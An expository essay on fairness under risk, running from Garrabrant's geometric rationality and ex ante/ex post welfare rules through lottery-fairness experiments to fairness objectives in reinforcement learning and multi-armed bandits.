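The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has defended choices that are fair but violate independence, under the name "geometric rationality". He calculates each person's expected utility from each lottery, then takes the geometric mean across people, with weights if some count for more than others. For two people with equal weights, this ranks options the same way as the ex ante Nash rule with a fallback of 0. If one utility function has all the weight, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

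Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice would like Atlanta and Bob would like Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would much prefer to either city and Alice likes about as much as Boston. They will go if the offer comes, but they have to decide what to do if it doesn't. Suppose Alice's utilities are 0.5 for Atlanta, 0.2 for Boston and 0.2 for California, and Bob's are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

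| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.224 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.283 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.462 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.420 |

Boston is better than Atlanta when these are the only options, but Atlanta is the better fallback when there is an 80% chance of going to California. This violates independence, because adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their ranking. The plain sum is the same for both cities in each case (0.6 alone and 1.08 as the fallback), so the reversal comes entirely from the concern for fairness. With these utilities, Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of California exceeds one in nine.

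A critic could try to exploit the couple when the California offer falls through. Their planned fallback is Atlanta, but they prefer Boston when the choice is only between those two cities, so the critic expects them to pay a penny to switch. Garrabrant answers that they don't want to switch, because when they decide what is fair to Alice, they still take into account the possible worlds where the offer came and Bob did very well. If California had never been a possibility, they would have paid the penny.

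Garrabrant calls this way of choosing "updateless". The couple learn that California is no longer available but keep following the policy that was best beforehand. In a comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, he argues that every case for expected utility he knows of assumes that people who observe something stop caring about the worlds where they would have observed something else. He thinks this is a mistake.

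Updateless choice goes further than resolute choice, in which a couple keep to a plan they have made. Garrabrant imagines that Alice and Bob were heading for California and had never discussed a fallback when the offer vanished. He thinks they might still work out which fallback they would have chosen and move to Atlanta.

The moment they count from now matters even more. Suppose that a month earlier, before Bob had an interview, the chance of California was only 5%, and that they would have had to name one city for every case in which they didn't go there. They would have named Boston, because 5% is less than one in nine. Bob can argue for Boston by counting from the earlier date, and Alice can argue for Atlanta by counting from the later one. If they agreed on a fallback while the offer was pending, Bradley and Stefánsson's reasoning favours Alice, because the agreement gave her a chance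 of Atlanta that Bob would be taking away. If they never discussed it, he would be breaking only a plan they might have made.

Some critics reply that the couple should use side payments. Suppose utility can pass between them one for one. If Atlanta is the fallback and Bob gives up 0.35 for Alice's benefit whenever they go to California, each of them expects 0.54. With Boston as the fallback, they can expect the same if he gives up 0.425 instead. They then have no reason of fairness to prefer Atlanta, and if Bob liked Boston even slightly more, they should choose it and let him compensate her. Garrabrant agrees that people who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximise the sum and then make the transfer. He chose a decision as large as where to live because he thinks efficient compensation would probably be impossible.

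Another objection is that a couple has no preferences of its own, only a procedure for making decisions, so its choices don't bear on what rationality requires. Garrabrant asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple does not. He thinks it makes sense for one person to treat their own conflicting desires in the same way.

One could also reply by accepting the couple's choices but denying that they violate independence. The couple could have a single utility function that depends on whether Bob got an offer. "Atlanta after a failed offer" would then be a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never any prospect of California", and could have a higher utility. This is Broome's solution again, with the history of the choice included in the outcome. But the history has to include more than the failed offer, because the geometric mean favours Boston as the fallback if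 the chance of an offer was 10%, but Atlanta if it was 12%. The couple's utility for living in Atlanta would therefore have to depend on how likely they once were to live somewhere else.

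## Valuing both chances and results: models and experiments

Garrabrant's formula depends only on expected utilities, so it rewards fair chances and ignores how unequal the results will be. Fleurbaey's rule does the reverse. Someone who cares about both needs a rule that combines them. The hospital's options from earlier sections show why:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Minimum, ex ante | Minimum, ex post | Average of the two |
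|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant two kidneys, both sound or both useless | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Toss for one sound kidney | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| Give it to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two transplants give Ann and Bob equal chances and equal results. The toss gives them only equal chances, and the outright gift gives them neither. It seems natural to rank the options in that order, but ex ante rules rank the two transplants equal to the toss, and impartial ex post rules rank the toss equal to the outright gift.

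*Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) takes this comparison from *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997). The 1997 paper proposes scoring each option by a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post value. In one version, the ex ante part applies the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, to people's expected incomes, and the ex post part averages the index over the possible results.

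Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, do the same with maximin, which produces the scores in the table. They first show that ex post maximin is more egalitarian than ex ante maximin by one general standard, because whenever the ex ante rule chooses a fixed amount for everyone in every state, so does the ex post rule. They still recommend a mixture, because the ex post rule alone assigns no value to the toss.

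### Saito's formula

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, gives a simple formula for such mixtures. Choose a welfare rule W and a number d between 0 and 1, and score each option by

d × W(E[u₁], …, E[uₙ]) + (1 − d) × E[W(u₁, …, uₙ)].

If d is 1, this is the ex ante version of W, and if d is 0, it is the ex post version.

Suppose W is the minimum. In the earlier choice, the safe option of a certain 1 each scores 1 whatever d is. The toss for a prize worth 3 is worth 1.5 ex ante and 0 ex post, so it scores 1.5d, which is higher than the safe option only if d is more than two-thirds. For a prize worth z, the threshold is 2/z, so a planner with d = 0.3 would toss for a prize of 7 but not for a prize of 6.

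The threshold also depends on how much extra weight W gives the worst-off person. Mongin and Pivato use a milder form of maximin called min-of-means. The planner considers a range of weights for each person and uses whichever weights give the lowest average. If Ann and Bob must each have a weight between ⅓ and ⅔, the worse-off person always gets ⅔. The outcome (3, 0) is then worth ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 3 = 1, the same as (1, 1). The toss is worth 1 ex post and 1.5 ex ante, so the planner prefers it to (1, 1) whenever d is above 0.

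Saito's derivation of the formula relies mainly on two axioms. Under the first, an option that is at least as good as another both ex ante and ex post is at least as good overall, so an option's overall value can depend only on its ex ante and ex post values. The second is a weak form of independence, which applies only when the prospect mixed into both options gives everyone the same certain amount. It makes the trade-off between the two values constant, so the overall score is a weighted average of them.

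The result covers any concave W that changes linearly as everyone's utilities move towards a common level. The minimum meets this condition, but the geometric mean does not. It gives (4, 0) a value of 0 and (2, 2) a value of 2, so linearity would require (3, 1), which is halfway between them, to have a value of 1, but its value is 1.73. One can still mix the two versions of the Nash rule, but Saito's theorem doesn't support doing so.

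Saito also shows how to measure d. We could ask a planner who uses maximin what guaranteed amount for each person would be as good as the toss for 3. If the answer is 0.9, then 1.5d = 0.9 and d is 0.6.

Gajdos and Maurin allow the weight on each concern to vary from case to case. Their main axiom is that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and for every person, and better in at least one state or for at least one person. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, the toss for 3 is then better than a certain 1 each, because it is equally good in both states and gives each person better prospects. It is worse than a certain 1.5 each, because it gives each person equally good prospects but is worse in both states. The toss is therefore worth more than 1, its ex post value, and less than 1.5, its ex ante value. With some further conditions, Gajdos and Maurin prove that whenever the ex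 ante and ex post values differ, the overall value lies strictly between them.

This theorem seems to rule out both pure views, but supporters of either would reject the axiom. Someone who cares only about results would deny that better prospects can make one option better than another when the two are equally good in every state. Saito's version of the axiom omits the strict part, which is why d can be 0 or 1.

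Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, combine the two concerns differently. They take a Gini-type average of what each person can expect and add a quadratic term for the correlation between people's fortunes. Their measure can favour both a shared fate and a lottery over an unfair allocation.

### What mixtures give up

A mixture of ex ante and ex post rules does not fully satisfy ex ante Pareto, independence or statewise dominance. Saito shows that, for anyone averse to inequality, the formula violates independence when d is above 0. When d is below 1, it violates correlation invariance, the principle that swapping one person's results between two equally likely states makes no difference. That principle would require indifference between the two transplants and the toss.

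In the kidney example, when d = ½, maximin ranks the toss above giving the kidney outright, which violates statewise dominance. Like Fleurbaey's rule, it also violates ex ante Pareto by ranking a guaranteed 0.3 for each patient above the toss.

Mongin and Pivato prove a related result without assuming expected utility. Suppose we can rank one person's prospects without knowing what anyone else will get, and this ranking is the same for every person. Suppose we can also rank the distributions in one state without knowing what would have happened in another, and this ranking is the same for every state. If the overall ranking is continuous, and any gain to anyone in any state is an improvement, the rule must be a weighted sum. A rule that responds to inequality must therefore violate at least one of these conditions.

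Valuing both chances and results doesn't prevent reversals either. With d = 0.8, a planner using maximin gives the toss for a prize of 3 a score of 1.2 and plans to award the prize, but will switch to the safe option when re-evaluating after the toss.

A mixture therefore has the drawbacks of both pure views. A planner who follows an ex ante rule can tell Ann and Bob that they both had better prospects under the chosen plan, and one who follows an ex post rule can tell them that no other option would have been better in every state. A planner who mixes the two rules sometimes can't give them either assurance.

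### Sharing chances in the laboratory

Saito designed the formula for people who have a stake in the result. In his example, a man finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and wonders whether to go secretly or toss a coin with his brother, who is just as keen. For W, Saito uses a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

own payoff − α × (amount the other is ahead) − β × (amount the other is behind).

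Here α measures envy and β measures guilt, and each term counts only when the amount is positive. If α is greater than β, the finder's best choice is either to keep the ticket or to share the chances equally. Sharing is best if d is at least (1 + α − β)/(α + β). With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the values Fehr and Schmidt assumed for 30% of people, d must be at least 0.875. In this model, people therefore share chances only if they care much more about equal chances than about equal results.

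Saito cites an experiment in which the economists Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni offered 60 subjects a choice between receiving one euro, giving one euro to the Red Cross, and a lottery with an equal chance of either. A quarter of the subjects chose the lottery. Unless they were indifferent between receiving the euro and giving it away, these subjects valued the shared chance itself.

How a division comes about also matters to people. In experiments by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), subjects accepted an unequal division that was bad for them but good for the group only if it came from a fair procedure. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010) and Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013) also tested whether people care about fair chances, fair results or both. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 experiment by Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, who found that people are especially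 reluctant to accept unequal results that come from luck rather than choice. We can't tell from these findings whether people who favour a fair lottery will still accept its result once they know it.

### Reversals after the draw

Andreoni and colleagues tested this with 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego. Each task divided 20 lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, and the family with the winning ticket would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already allocated ten of the tickets, often very unequally, and the subject allocated the other ten. Subjects saw photographs of possible recipients but did not know which family was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

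In about two-thirds of tasks, subjects evened out the families' overall chances. If the computer had given all ten of its tickets to family A, for example, they gave all ten of theirs to family B. Later, some subjects learned that the winning ticket was one of their ten, but not which one, and had an unexpected opportunity to divide those ten again. They usually changed to five for each family. In the example, this has a large effect on A's overall chance:

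| Subject's choices | A's overall chance | A's chance once the computer's tickets are out |
|---|---|---|
| All ten to B, with no revision | 50% | 0% |
| All ten to B, then five each | 75% | 50% |
| Five each from the start | 75% | 50% |

A subject who always revises in this way gives A the same chances as one who splits the tickets evenly from the start. Yet few subjects chose an even split at the start. One group of 72 did so in only 10.4% of tasks.

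Across the four main groups (239 subjects), subjects first equalised the overall chances and then switched to an even split of the remaining tickets in 44.3% of the recorded pairs of choices. They equalised the overall chances and then left them alone in only 17.2%. Subjects who had already made choices both before and after learning which tickets remained made this switch at similar rates, so inexperience does not seem to explain it.

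Most subjects preferred the division they chose, rather than picking at random between options they thought equally good. After the first division, the experimenters offered to raise the prize if the subject gave all ten tickets to the family that had received fewer. Subjects refused an extra 10 cents in 75% of tasks and an extra $5 in 47%. They were somewhat less attached to their revised divisions, but they still kept them in 56% of tasks when going back to the original would have added 10 cents to the prize.

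The even split that Andreoni and colleagues call "ex post fair" equalises the remaining chances, not the results, because one family gets $10 and the other gets nothing whatever the subject does. The ex post part of Saito's formula is therefore the same for every division, so the experiment can't measure d. Any d above 0 favours equal overall chances at the start and, for a planner who starts afresh, equal remaining chances after the news. If d is 0, every division is equally good. The reversals therefore look more like naive choice with an ex ante rule than like a change from caring about chances to caring about results.

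### Did subjects want to commit?

If subjects regarded their revisions as lapses, they should have wanted to prevent them. The group of 72 first did four tasks in which they could notice their own tendency to revise. In the next four, they could say whether they wanted to keep the option to revise, wanted to give it up or did not mind. They wanted to give it up 40.6% of the time and to keep it 30.2% of the time, and did not mind the rest of the time.

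On its own, this suggests that many subjects wanted to bind themselves to the fair plan. But the demand for commitment came mostly from people who had little use for it:

| Behaviour in the first four tasks | Wanted to commit | Wanted to stay free |
|---|---|---|
| Never revised | over 65% | 12% |
| Revised twice, each time from equal overall chances to an even split | 17% | over 50% |

People who had no intention of revising may have committed only to avoid entering their choice twice. When subjects chose to stay free to revise, they revised 85.4% of the time. In another group of 79 subjects, about 80% of those who had a preference between committing and staying free would not give it up for an extra 25 cents in the prize.

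The experimenters also asked 46 subjects to decide in advance what to do if one of their own tickets won. Someone who wants equal overall chances should repeat the original division, since it already assigns each ticket to a family. But 57% of the advance instructions split the tickets evenly, and only 16% kept the overall chances equal. These figures are close to those for revisions made after the news, so the change of mind doesn't depend on having just heard it.

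Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most subjects follow a simple moral rule of treating people equally when only luck distinguishes them. Before the draw, subjects who apply this rule take the computer's tickets into account. After the draw, those tickets are worthless, and the rule seems to require splitting the rest evenly. Subjects' explanations fit this account. Those who had reversed typically wrote that they were giving both families an equal chance, and several gave their reason for revising as "same as before". None mentioned any tension between the two choices.

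The evidence from advance instructions seems strong, because a planner who feared a later lapse would have used the instructions to prevent it. It is less clear that subjects understood how their instructions affected the families' overall chances. Andreoni and colleagues found similar patterns in a simpler task, in which subjects divided a sum of money and a coin flip determined whether their division or a fixed one would count. They take this as a sign that confusion does not fully explain the patterns, but they leave the question open.

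### When the people choosing have a stake

Subjects in the Kenyan experiment had nothing to gain for themselves. Andreoni and colleagues cite one earlier study with evidence on reversals in which the people deciding were also the people affected. Its 202 subjects played in pairs, in a game much like the one Trautmann and Wakker proposed. A random draw decided which player would be offered €9 and which €1. If both accepted, they received those amounts. Otherwise, each received €2.

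As in the safe-or-toss case, the draw offers better prospects but an unequal result. A planner who used Saito's formula with maximin would give a score of 5d + (1 − d) to a plan to accept either division, which is more than 2 if d is above a quarter. After the draw, the same planner would reject the division, because €1 is less than €2.

Of the subjects who decided before the draw, 41.8% agreed to accept the division that would be worse for them, compared with 26.9% of those who decided only after an unfavourable draw. With samples this small, the difference is only weak evidence of a real change. When subjects who had decided beforehand could reconsider, about one in five changed their choice. But of the 21 who had agreed to accept the worse division and then drew it, ten withdrew their agreement.

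These figures suggest that a substantial minority will stand by a fair draw they have lost. Fairness may be the reason, but accepting the bad division costs a player €1 and gives the other player €7 more, which would also appeal to someone who wants to maximise the total. Those who withdraw may be acting out of self-interest. Andreoni and colleagues add that players may hope before the draw that their generosity will be returned, and may revise their beliefs about what the other player will do. Players were also not asked whether they wanted to commit themselves.

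### From behaviour to principles

Experiments cannot establish which welfare rule is right, but they are relevant to arguments that appeal to intuition. Diamond's objection relies on the judgement that tossing a fair coin for a good is better than simply giving it to one person. The Kenyan experiment suggests that many people, not only theorists, share this judgement and will pass up a larger donation to act on it.

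But the same subjects also made revisions that undid the equal chances they had created. Anyone who cites their first choice in support of fair chances has to explain why we should disregard the second. Together, the two choices also don't support mixing ex ante and ex post rules, because both concerned chances and neither could make the results more equal.

The behaviour bears more directly on whether a fair plan will last. Andreoni and colleagues give the example of health insurance. If everyone can buy fairly priced cover while healthy, people have equal opportunities. But some will not buy it and will later fall ill, and the public may then want to stop insurers from charging them more. People who expect this have less reason to buy insurance early. A society of people like these subjects could agree on equal opportunity at the start and later agree to undo it. The subjects were students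 at one university, few of them strongly conservative, deciding about $10 donations, so it is uncertain how far this applies to national policy.

A more informative experiment would show subjects that revising gives family A a 75% chance overall, then ask them to choose again. If most kept to their first division, the reversals would look like mistakes, and resolute choice would be closer to what people want on reflection. If they still split the tickets evenly, they would seem to believe that fairness depends on how one treats people at each step, whatever this does to their overall chances. A formula that scores whole plans by their possible outcomes would then miss part of what these subjects mean by fairness.

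## An AI that serves many people over time

A scheduling assistant shared by an office, or a program that ranks patients for a hospital, makes thousands of choices that affect many people. Engineers often build such systems with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. Because these systems affect many people, the formula for the reward also determines whether the system promotes fair chances or fair results, even if its designers never considered the question.

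### Rewards, policies and two objectives

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the AI chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A memoryless (or Markovian) policy depends only on the current state. A run's return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted. If there is a single reward function and the run has no fixed end, there is always a memoryless policy with the highest expected return.

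Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, give each affected person a separate reward function. Each run then produces a list of returns, R₁ to Rₙ, and a welfare rule W can enter in two places:

- ex ante: W(E[R₁], …, E[Rₙ])
- ex post: E[W(R₁, …, Rₙ)]

Researchers in this field call the first "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) and *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) give the standard advice, which is to use the first when people care about the average over many runs and the second when they care about each run. For example, a firm that processes thousands of videos a day can look at averages, but a patient who has a treatment only once cares about that one result. Fairness also depends on whether the same people take part in every run, because if each run serves a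 new pair, a good average does not compensate the person who lost.

Putting returns directly into W assumes that people's utility rises in proportion to their reward. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption with a more general objective, G(E[F(R₁, …, Rₙ)]). F converts the returns of each run into utilities, and G combines the expected utilities. If Ann's tenth hour on a shared machine is worth less to her than her first, F can give it less utility. G can be the Nash rule or another ex ante rule. F can also penalise inequality within a run, so the objective can depend on both chances and results.

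### What ordinary training rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to raise its average reward. If the reward for each attempt is a concave function W of the parties' utilities from that attempt, training maximises E[W], the ex post objective. A training method that pursued the ex ante objective would have to average each party's utility over many attempts before applying W.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, trained a language model with a reward of this kind, √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. U depends on the quality of the answer, its length and how long the model takes to reason. L combines quality and length with a score for laying out the choice as a game and solving it correctly, so it is closer to a list of what a developer wants from the model than to a measure of anyone's well-being. The reward is zero if either U or L is zero, which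 is partly why Zhu and colleagues chose it.

They compared the square-root reward with one that adds U and L with equal weight. On mathematics problems, the average of √(UL) was 0.500 with the square-root reward and 0.426 with the sum. This measure favours the square-root reward, which uses the same formula, but the user's welfare was also higher with that reward (0.417, against 0.292 with the sum), while the model's was slightly lower (0.611 against 0.626).

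Now suppose a shared assistant has the same reward, but the two parties are Ann and Bob. It can give an answer worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.1 to Bob, one with the values reversed, or a compromise worth 0.4 to each. Either lopsided answer earns √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and the compromise earns 0.4, so training favours the compromise. But a coin toss between the lopsided answers would give each person an expected 0.5, so choosing the compromise violates ex ante Pareto. This happens because training scores each answer separately, so the coin toss earns an average of only 0.3.

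### Two rounds with one unit each

A small example shows how the two objectives treat repeated choices. In each of two rounds, the AI gives one indivisible unit to Ann or Bob:

| Policy | Possible totals | Product of expected totals | Expected product of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin each round | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| One coin for both rounds | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 1 | 0 |
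| Ann first, then Bob | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Coin for the first unit, then the other person | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

All four policies give each person an expected total of 1, so the ex ante Nash rule ranks them equally. With a fresh coin, the product of the two totals is 1 half the time, when the totals are equal, and 0 otherwise, so the expected product is 0.5.

A memoryless policy cannot do better than that ex post. If the state is the same in both rounds, the policy has to give Ann the unit with the same probability p each time. The expected product is then 2p(1 − p), at most 0.5. To alternate, the AI needs to know which round it is in, and to follow the last policy, it has to remember who got the first unit. If it matters who goes first, the last policy is the most attractive of the four, because it gives both people equal totals and the same chance of going first.

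### Why planning one step at a time fails

Most planning methods for Markov decision processes use the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ (r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]).

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The equation lets a planner work backwards from the end of the process. It depends on returns being sums, because past rewards then add the same constant to every option and cannot change which action is best now. Under the Nash or maximin rule, past rewards can change which action is best. If Ann already has the first unit, giving the second to Bob raises the Nash product from 0 to 1, while giving it to Ann leaves it at 0. If Bob has the first unit, the product rises only if Ann gets the second.

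Under the ex post objective, adding everyone's running total to the state solves the problem. Kim and colleagues then define the reward for each step as the change it makes to W:

W(totals after the step) − W(totals before it).

Over a run, these changes add up to W of the final totals, so ordinary methods apply again. But the number of states can become enormous. *Sequential Fair Resource Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Hassanzadeh, Kreačić and colleagues, 2023) studies a supplier who divides a fixed stock among customers as their orders arrive and wants to maximise the expected sum of the logarithms of the customers' utilities. The state has to include every past order and allocation, so the exact calculation soon becomes intractable.

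Their approximation assumes future orders will match their expected size, and gives each customer their total demand or a common limit, whichever is smaller. With a stock of 10 and demands of 2, 5 and 7, the limit is 4 and the customers get 2, 4 and 4. This method holds back too much stock for orders that may never come, so a second version reduces the forecasts for customers whose orders are hard to predict.

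Running totals are not enough for the ex ante objective, because the best choice after heads depends on what people would have received on tails, and a record of what actually happened does not include that. The planner therefore has to choose the whole policy at once. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) does this by working with the probability that a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Each person's expected return is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so finding the best policy becomes a standard problem of maximising a concave function.

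Mandal and Gan also argue for the Nash rule in particular. They show that it is the only rule, up to a rescaling that preserves its ranking, that satisfies four axioms: ex ante Pareto, equal treatment of people, continuity, and a condition under which only the ratios between people's expected returns matter. The last condition removes the need to compare people's utilities, and it excludes maximin and Gini rules. The result does not contradict Harsanyi's because none of the four axioms requires independence. They also prove that the Nash policy gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would expect under the maximin policy, which is a weak guarantee for a large group.

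An ex ante policy also raises the problem of reversal. If engineers compute the policy once and the AI follows it, the AI acts like a resolute chooser. If the AI instead makes a new plan at every step, it acts like the naive planner and may abandon a fair plan after the toss.

### Remembering who has had what

Alamdari and colleagues point out that fairness over time depends on when someone checks. Suppose a programme sends 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. It can send 20,000 a month to the first country for two months and then 20,000 a month to the second, or 10,000 a month to each throughout. Both countries end up with 40,000, but the first schedule leaves the second country without vaccine for two months. "Long-term" fairness has to hold only at the end, "periodic" fairness at regular intervals, "anytime" fairness at every step, and "bounded" fairness at specified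 events, such as every millionth dose.

Adding up a fairness score for each check can still miss whether the same person is always ahead. If Ann is one unit ahead of Bob this week, a score based on the size of the gap will be the same next week whether Ann or Bob is one unit ahead. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding up how far each person is above or below the average at each check, and penalising the square of that sum. Leads in opposite directions then cancel out, so the penalty is larger when the same person stays ahead.

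They also show that a finite memory is enough for an AI to keep track of how well each person has done exactly when that measure has finitely many possible values and a finite-state machine could compute it from the history. A finite memory is therefore not enough for running totals that can grow forever, although such totals cause no difficulty in a short run.

An AI with such a memory has more to learn, since it may need to act differently for each combination of totals. Alamdari and colleagues speed up learning by using the known rules that the memory follows. After the AI serves a customer, the training program works out what the result would have been if the memory had held other totals, and adds these imagined cases to the training data. In one simulation, a shop gave out one doughnut at a time to five customers who were not always at the counter. An AI trained this way achieved higher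 accumulated Nash welfare than one with the same memory but without the extra cases. It also did better than a neural network that learned its own summary of the past. The method again did best in a second simulation, where a bank had to balance loans between two groups. In both simulations, the AI maximised an expected score for the actual history, so the objective was ex post and giving people equal chances did not in itself raise the score.

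Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting the memory fade. They replace each person's running total with

Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where uₜ is what the person gets at step t and γ is between 0 and 1. If nobody can get more than 1 per step, Z never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), however long the run. With γ = 0.9, a benefit loses half its weight in about seven steps, and with γ = 0.99 in about 69.

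In one of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Ann is alone for ten steps and gets one unit at each, and then Bob joins. A maximin rule with perfect memory gives Bob the next ten units. With γ = 0.9, Ann's ten units count as only about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and they continue to fade, so Bob gets five units in a row before Ann's next turn. Kumar and Yeoh consider it unfair to hold against Ann the full value of what she got before Bob arrived.

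In one test, an AI distributed two items per step among ten people, two of whom consistently gained more from them. With perfect memory, the AI learned to be fair in runs of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than an AI without any memory, while AIs with fading memory still kept inequality low. The best γ depended on the welfare rule. A value of 0.9 was enough for the Nash rule, but maximin needed 0.99 because its reward changes only when the worst-off person's position does.

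These results show that large running totals can make learning harder. Fading is one remedy, but an AI with a maximin rule can instead store how far each person is ahead of the worst off. These gaps lead to the same choices and stay small as long as the AI is fair. Alamdari and colleagues tested such a memory, but Kumar and Yeoh did not. They also trained all their AIs for one million steps, which allows 10,000 runs of 100 steps but only 100 runs of 10,000 steps, so the AI had fewer complete runs to learn from in the longer tasks.

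Kumar and Yeoh support forgetting by citing research showing that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. This research describes how people judge, and someone who lost out early may reasonably think differently. Kumar and Yeoh accept that correcting old disparities is crucial in long-term healthcare and education funding. In those fields, forgetting would give a disparity less weight the longer it went uncorrected.

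### Choosing the moment and the span

Whether a judgement is ex ante or ex post depends on which uncertainty has already resolved. In two papers on drug trials, an algorithm treats patients one at a time and learns which of several drugs works best. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) calculates each patient's expected benefit before the algorithm picks a drug, then takes the geometric mean across patients. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) takes the geometric mean across patients for each possible sequence of drugs, then averages over the sequences. Ghosh argues that this suits a trial better, because each group of patients goes through a single, irreversible sequence of treatments.

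Suppose one drug has an average benefit of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the algorithm picks one at random for each of two patients. Each patient's expected benefit is 0.5, so Barman and colleagues' measure is 0.5. On Ghosh's measure, the sequence is worth 0.9 if both get the better drug, 0.1 if both get the worse one and 0.3 if they get one each, for an average of 0.4.

The stricter measure uses the geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one patient gets a drug that never works, so Ghosh has to assume that every drug has some benefit on average. Under that assumption, an algorithm that first tries the drugs in rotation performs about as well on the stricter measure as earlier algorithms did on the weaker one. For k drugs and T patients, its shortfall from always using the best drug shrinks roughly in proportion to √(k/T).

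Even so, Ghosh's measure is only partly ex post. It assigns each patient the average benefit of the drug they got, whether or not the drug helped them.

An AI may also need to consider several time spans at once. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, imagine a firm that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. Harm rises steeply around a daily dose of 25 and, separately, around a monthly dose of 400. On the worst task, the most skilled worker absorbs an average of 17.5 a day, and the others 28 and 56. If the firm considers each day alone, it should always give that task to the most skilled worker. But over 30 days this worker would absorb 525, so sharing the task is better when the firm considers the whole month. Mertens and colleagues find that optimising for one day, one month or the long-run average leads to different schedules,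 and that considering all three leads to another.

An assistant that serves an office could apply the Nash rule over one task, one session or its whole deployment. A longer span allows people to trade. Suppose a slot on a shared machine is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. If the assistant applies the rule to each day separately, it tosses a coin both times, and each person expects a total of 2. If it applies the rule to both days together, it gives Ann the slot on Monday and Bob the slot on Tuesday, and each gets 3.

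But a long span can also let past benefits decide today's choice. Suppose Ann has already had 20 from the assistant and Bob 10, and a new slot is worth 1.9 to Ann and 1 to Bob. The Nash rule gives the slot to Bob, because the product of their totals is then 20 × 11 = 220, compared with 21.9 × 10 = 219 if Ann gets it. That may be right if Ann got her 20 at Bob's expense, but it seems wrong if she uses the assistant more often at times when nobody else wants it. A sensible ledger would therefore record contests over scarce things, starting when both people have a claim, rather than everything the assistant has done for each of them.

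### When fair chances lead to fair totals

If the AI tosses a fresh coin in each of N rounds to decide who gets one unit, the product of expected totals is N²/4 and the expected product of totals is N²/4 − N/4. The second is smaller by a fraction 1/N, which is one half for two rounds, as in the table, but only 1% for 100 rounds. So over many rounds, a memoryless coin loses little under the ex post Nash rule.

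Approval comes more slowly under maximin. After 100 rounds, the two people's totals differ by about 8 units on average, and the worse-off person can expect about 46 units instead of 50. After 10,000 rounds, the average difference is about 80, which is larger in units but a much smaller share of the total.

This works only if the stakes are similar. With unequal stakes, the shortfall is the sum of their squares divided by the square of their sum. If one round is worth 91 and nine others are worth 1 each, the shortfall is 83%, compared with 10% for ten equal rounds. It is larger because small wins can't make up for a large loss, such as losing a kidney.

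The draws also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong when an AI runs as many copies at once. If every copy alternates but starts with Ann, and most sessions involve only one unit, Ann gets nearly everything. Tossing a new coin in each session avoids this without any communication between copies. But copies that generate their random numbers from the same starting value will all make the same draw, so a single toss decides every round. A shared record would let the copies take turns exactly, but it would require storing information about each user and deciding whether two accounts belong to the same person.

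An AI may also have to choose one option for everyone. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) applies the Nash rule to people's shares of the decisions instead of their utilities. A person's share is the probability that the AI picks an option they favour. If two people favour one option and a third favours another, the rule maximises p × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first option, so p = ⅔. Over many rounds, the third person gets their way about a third of the time, whereas under a majority vote they never would. The rule does not depend on how much anyone gains, so it can give someone a third of the decisions on a matter they hardly care about.

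### Lotteries in machine-learned allocation

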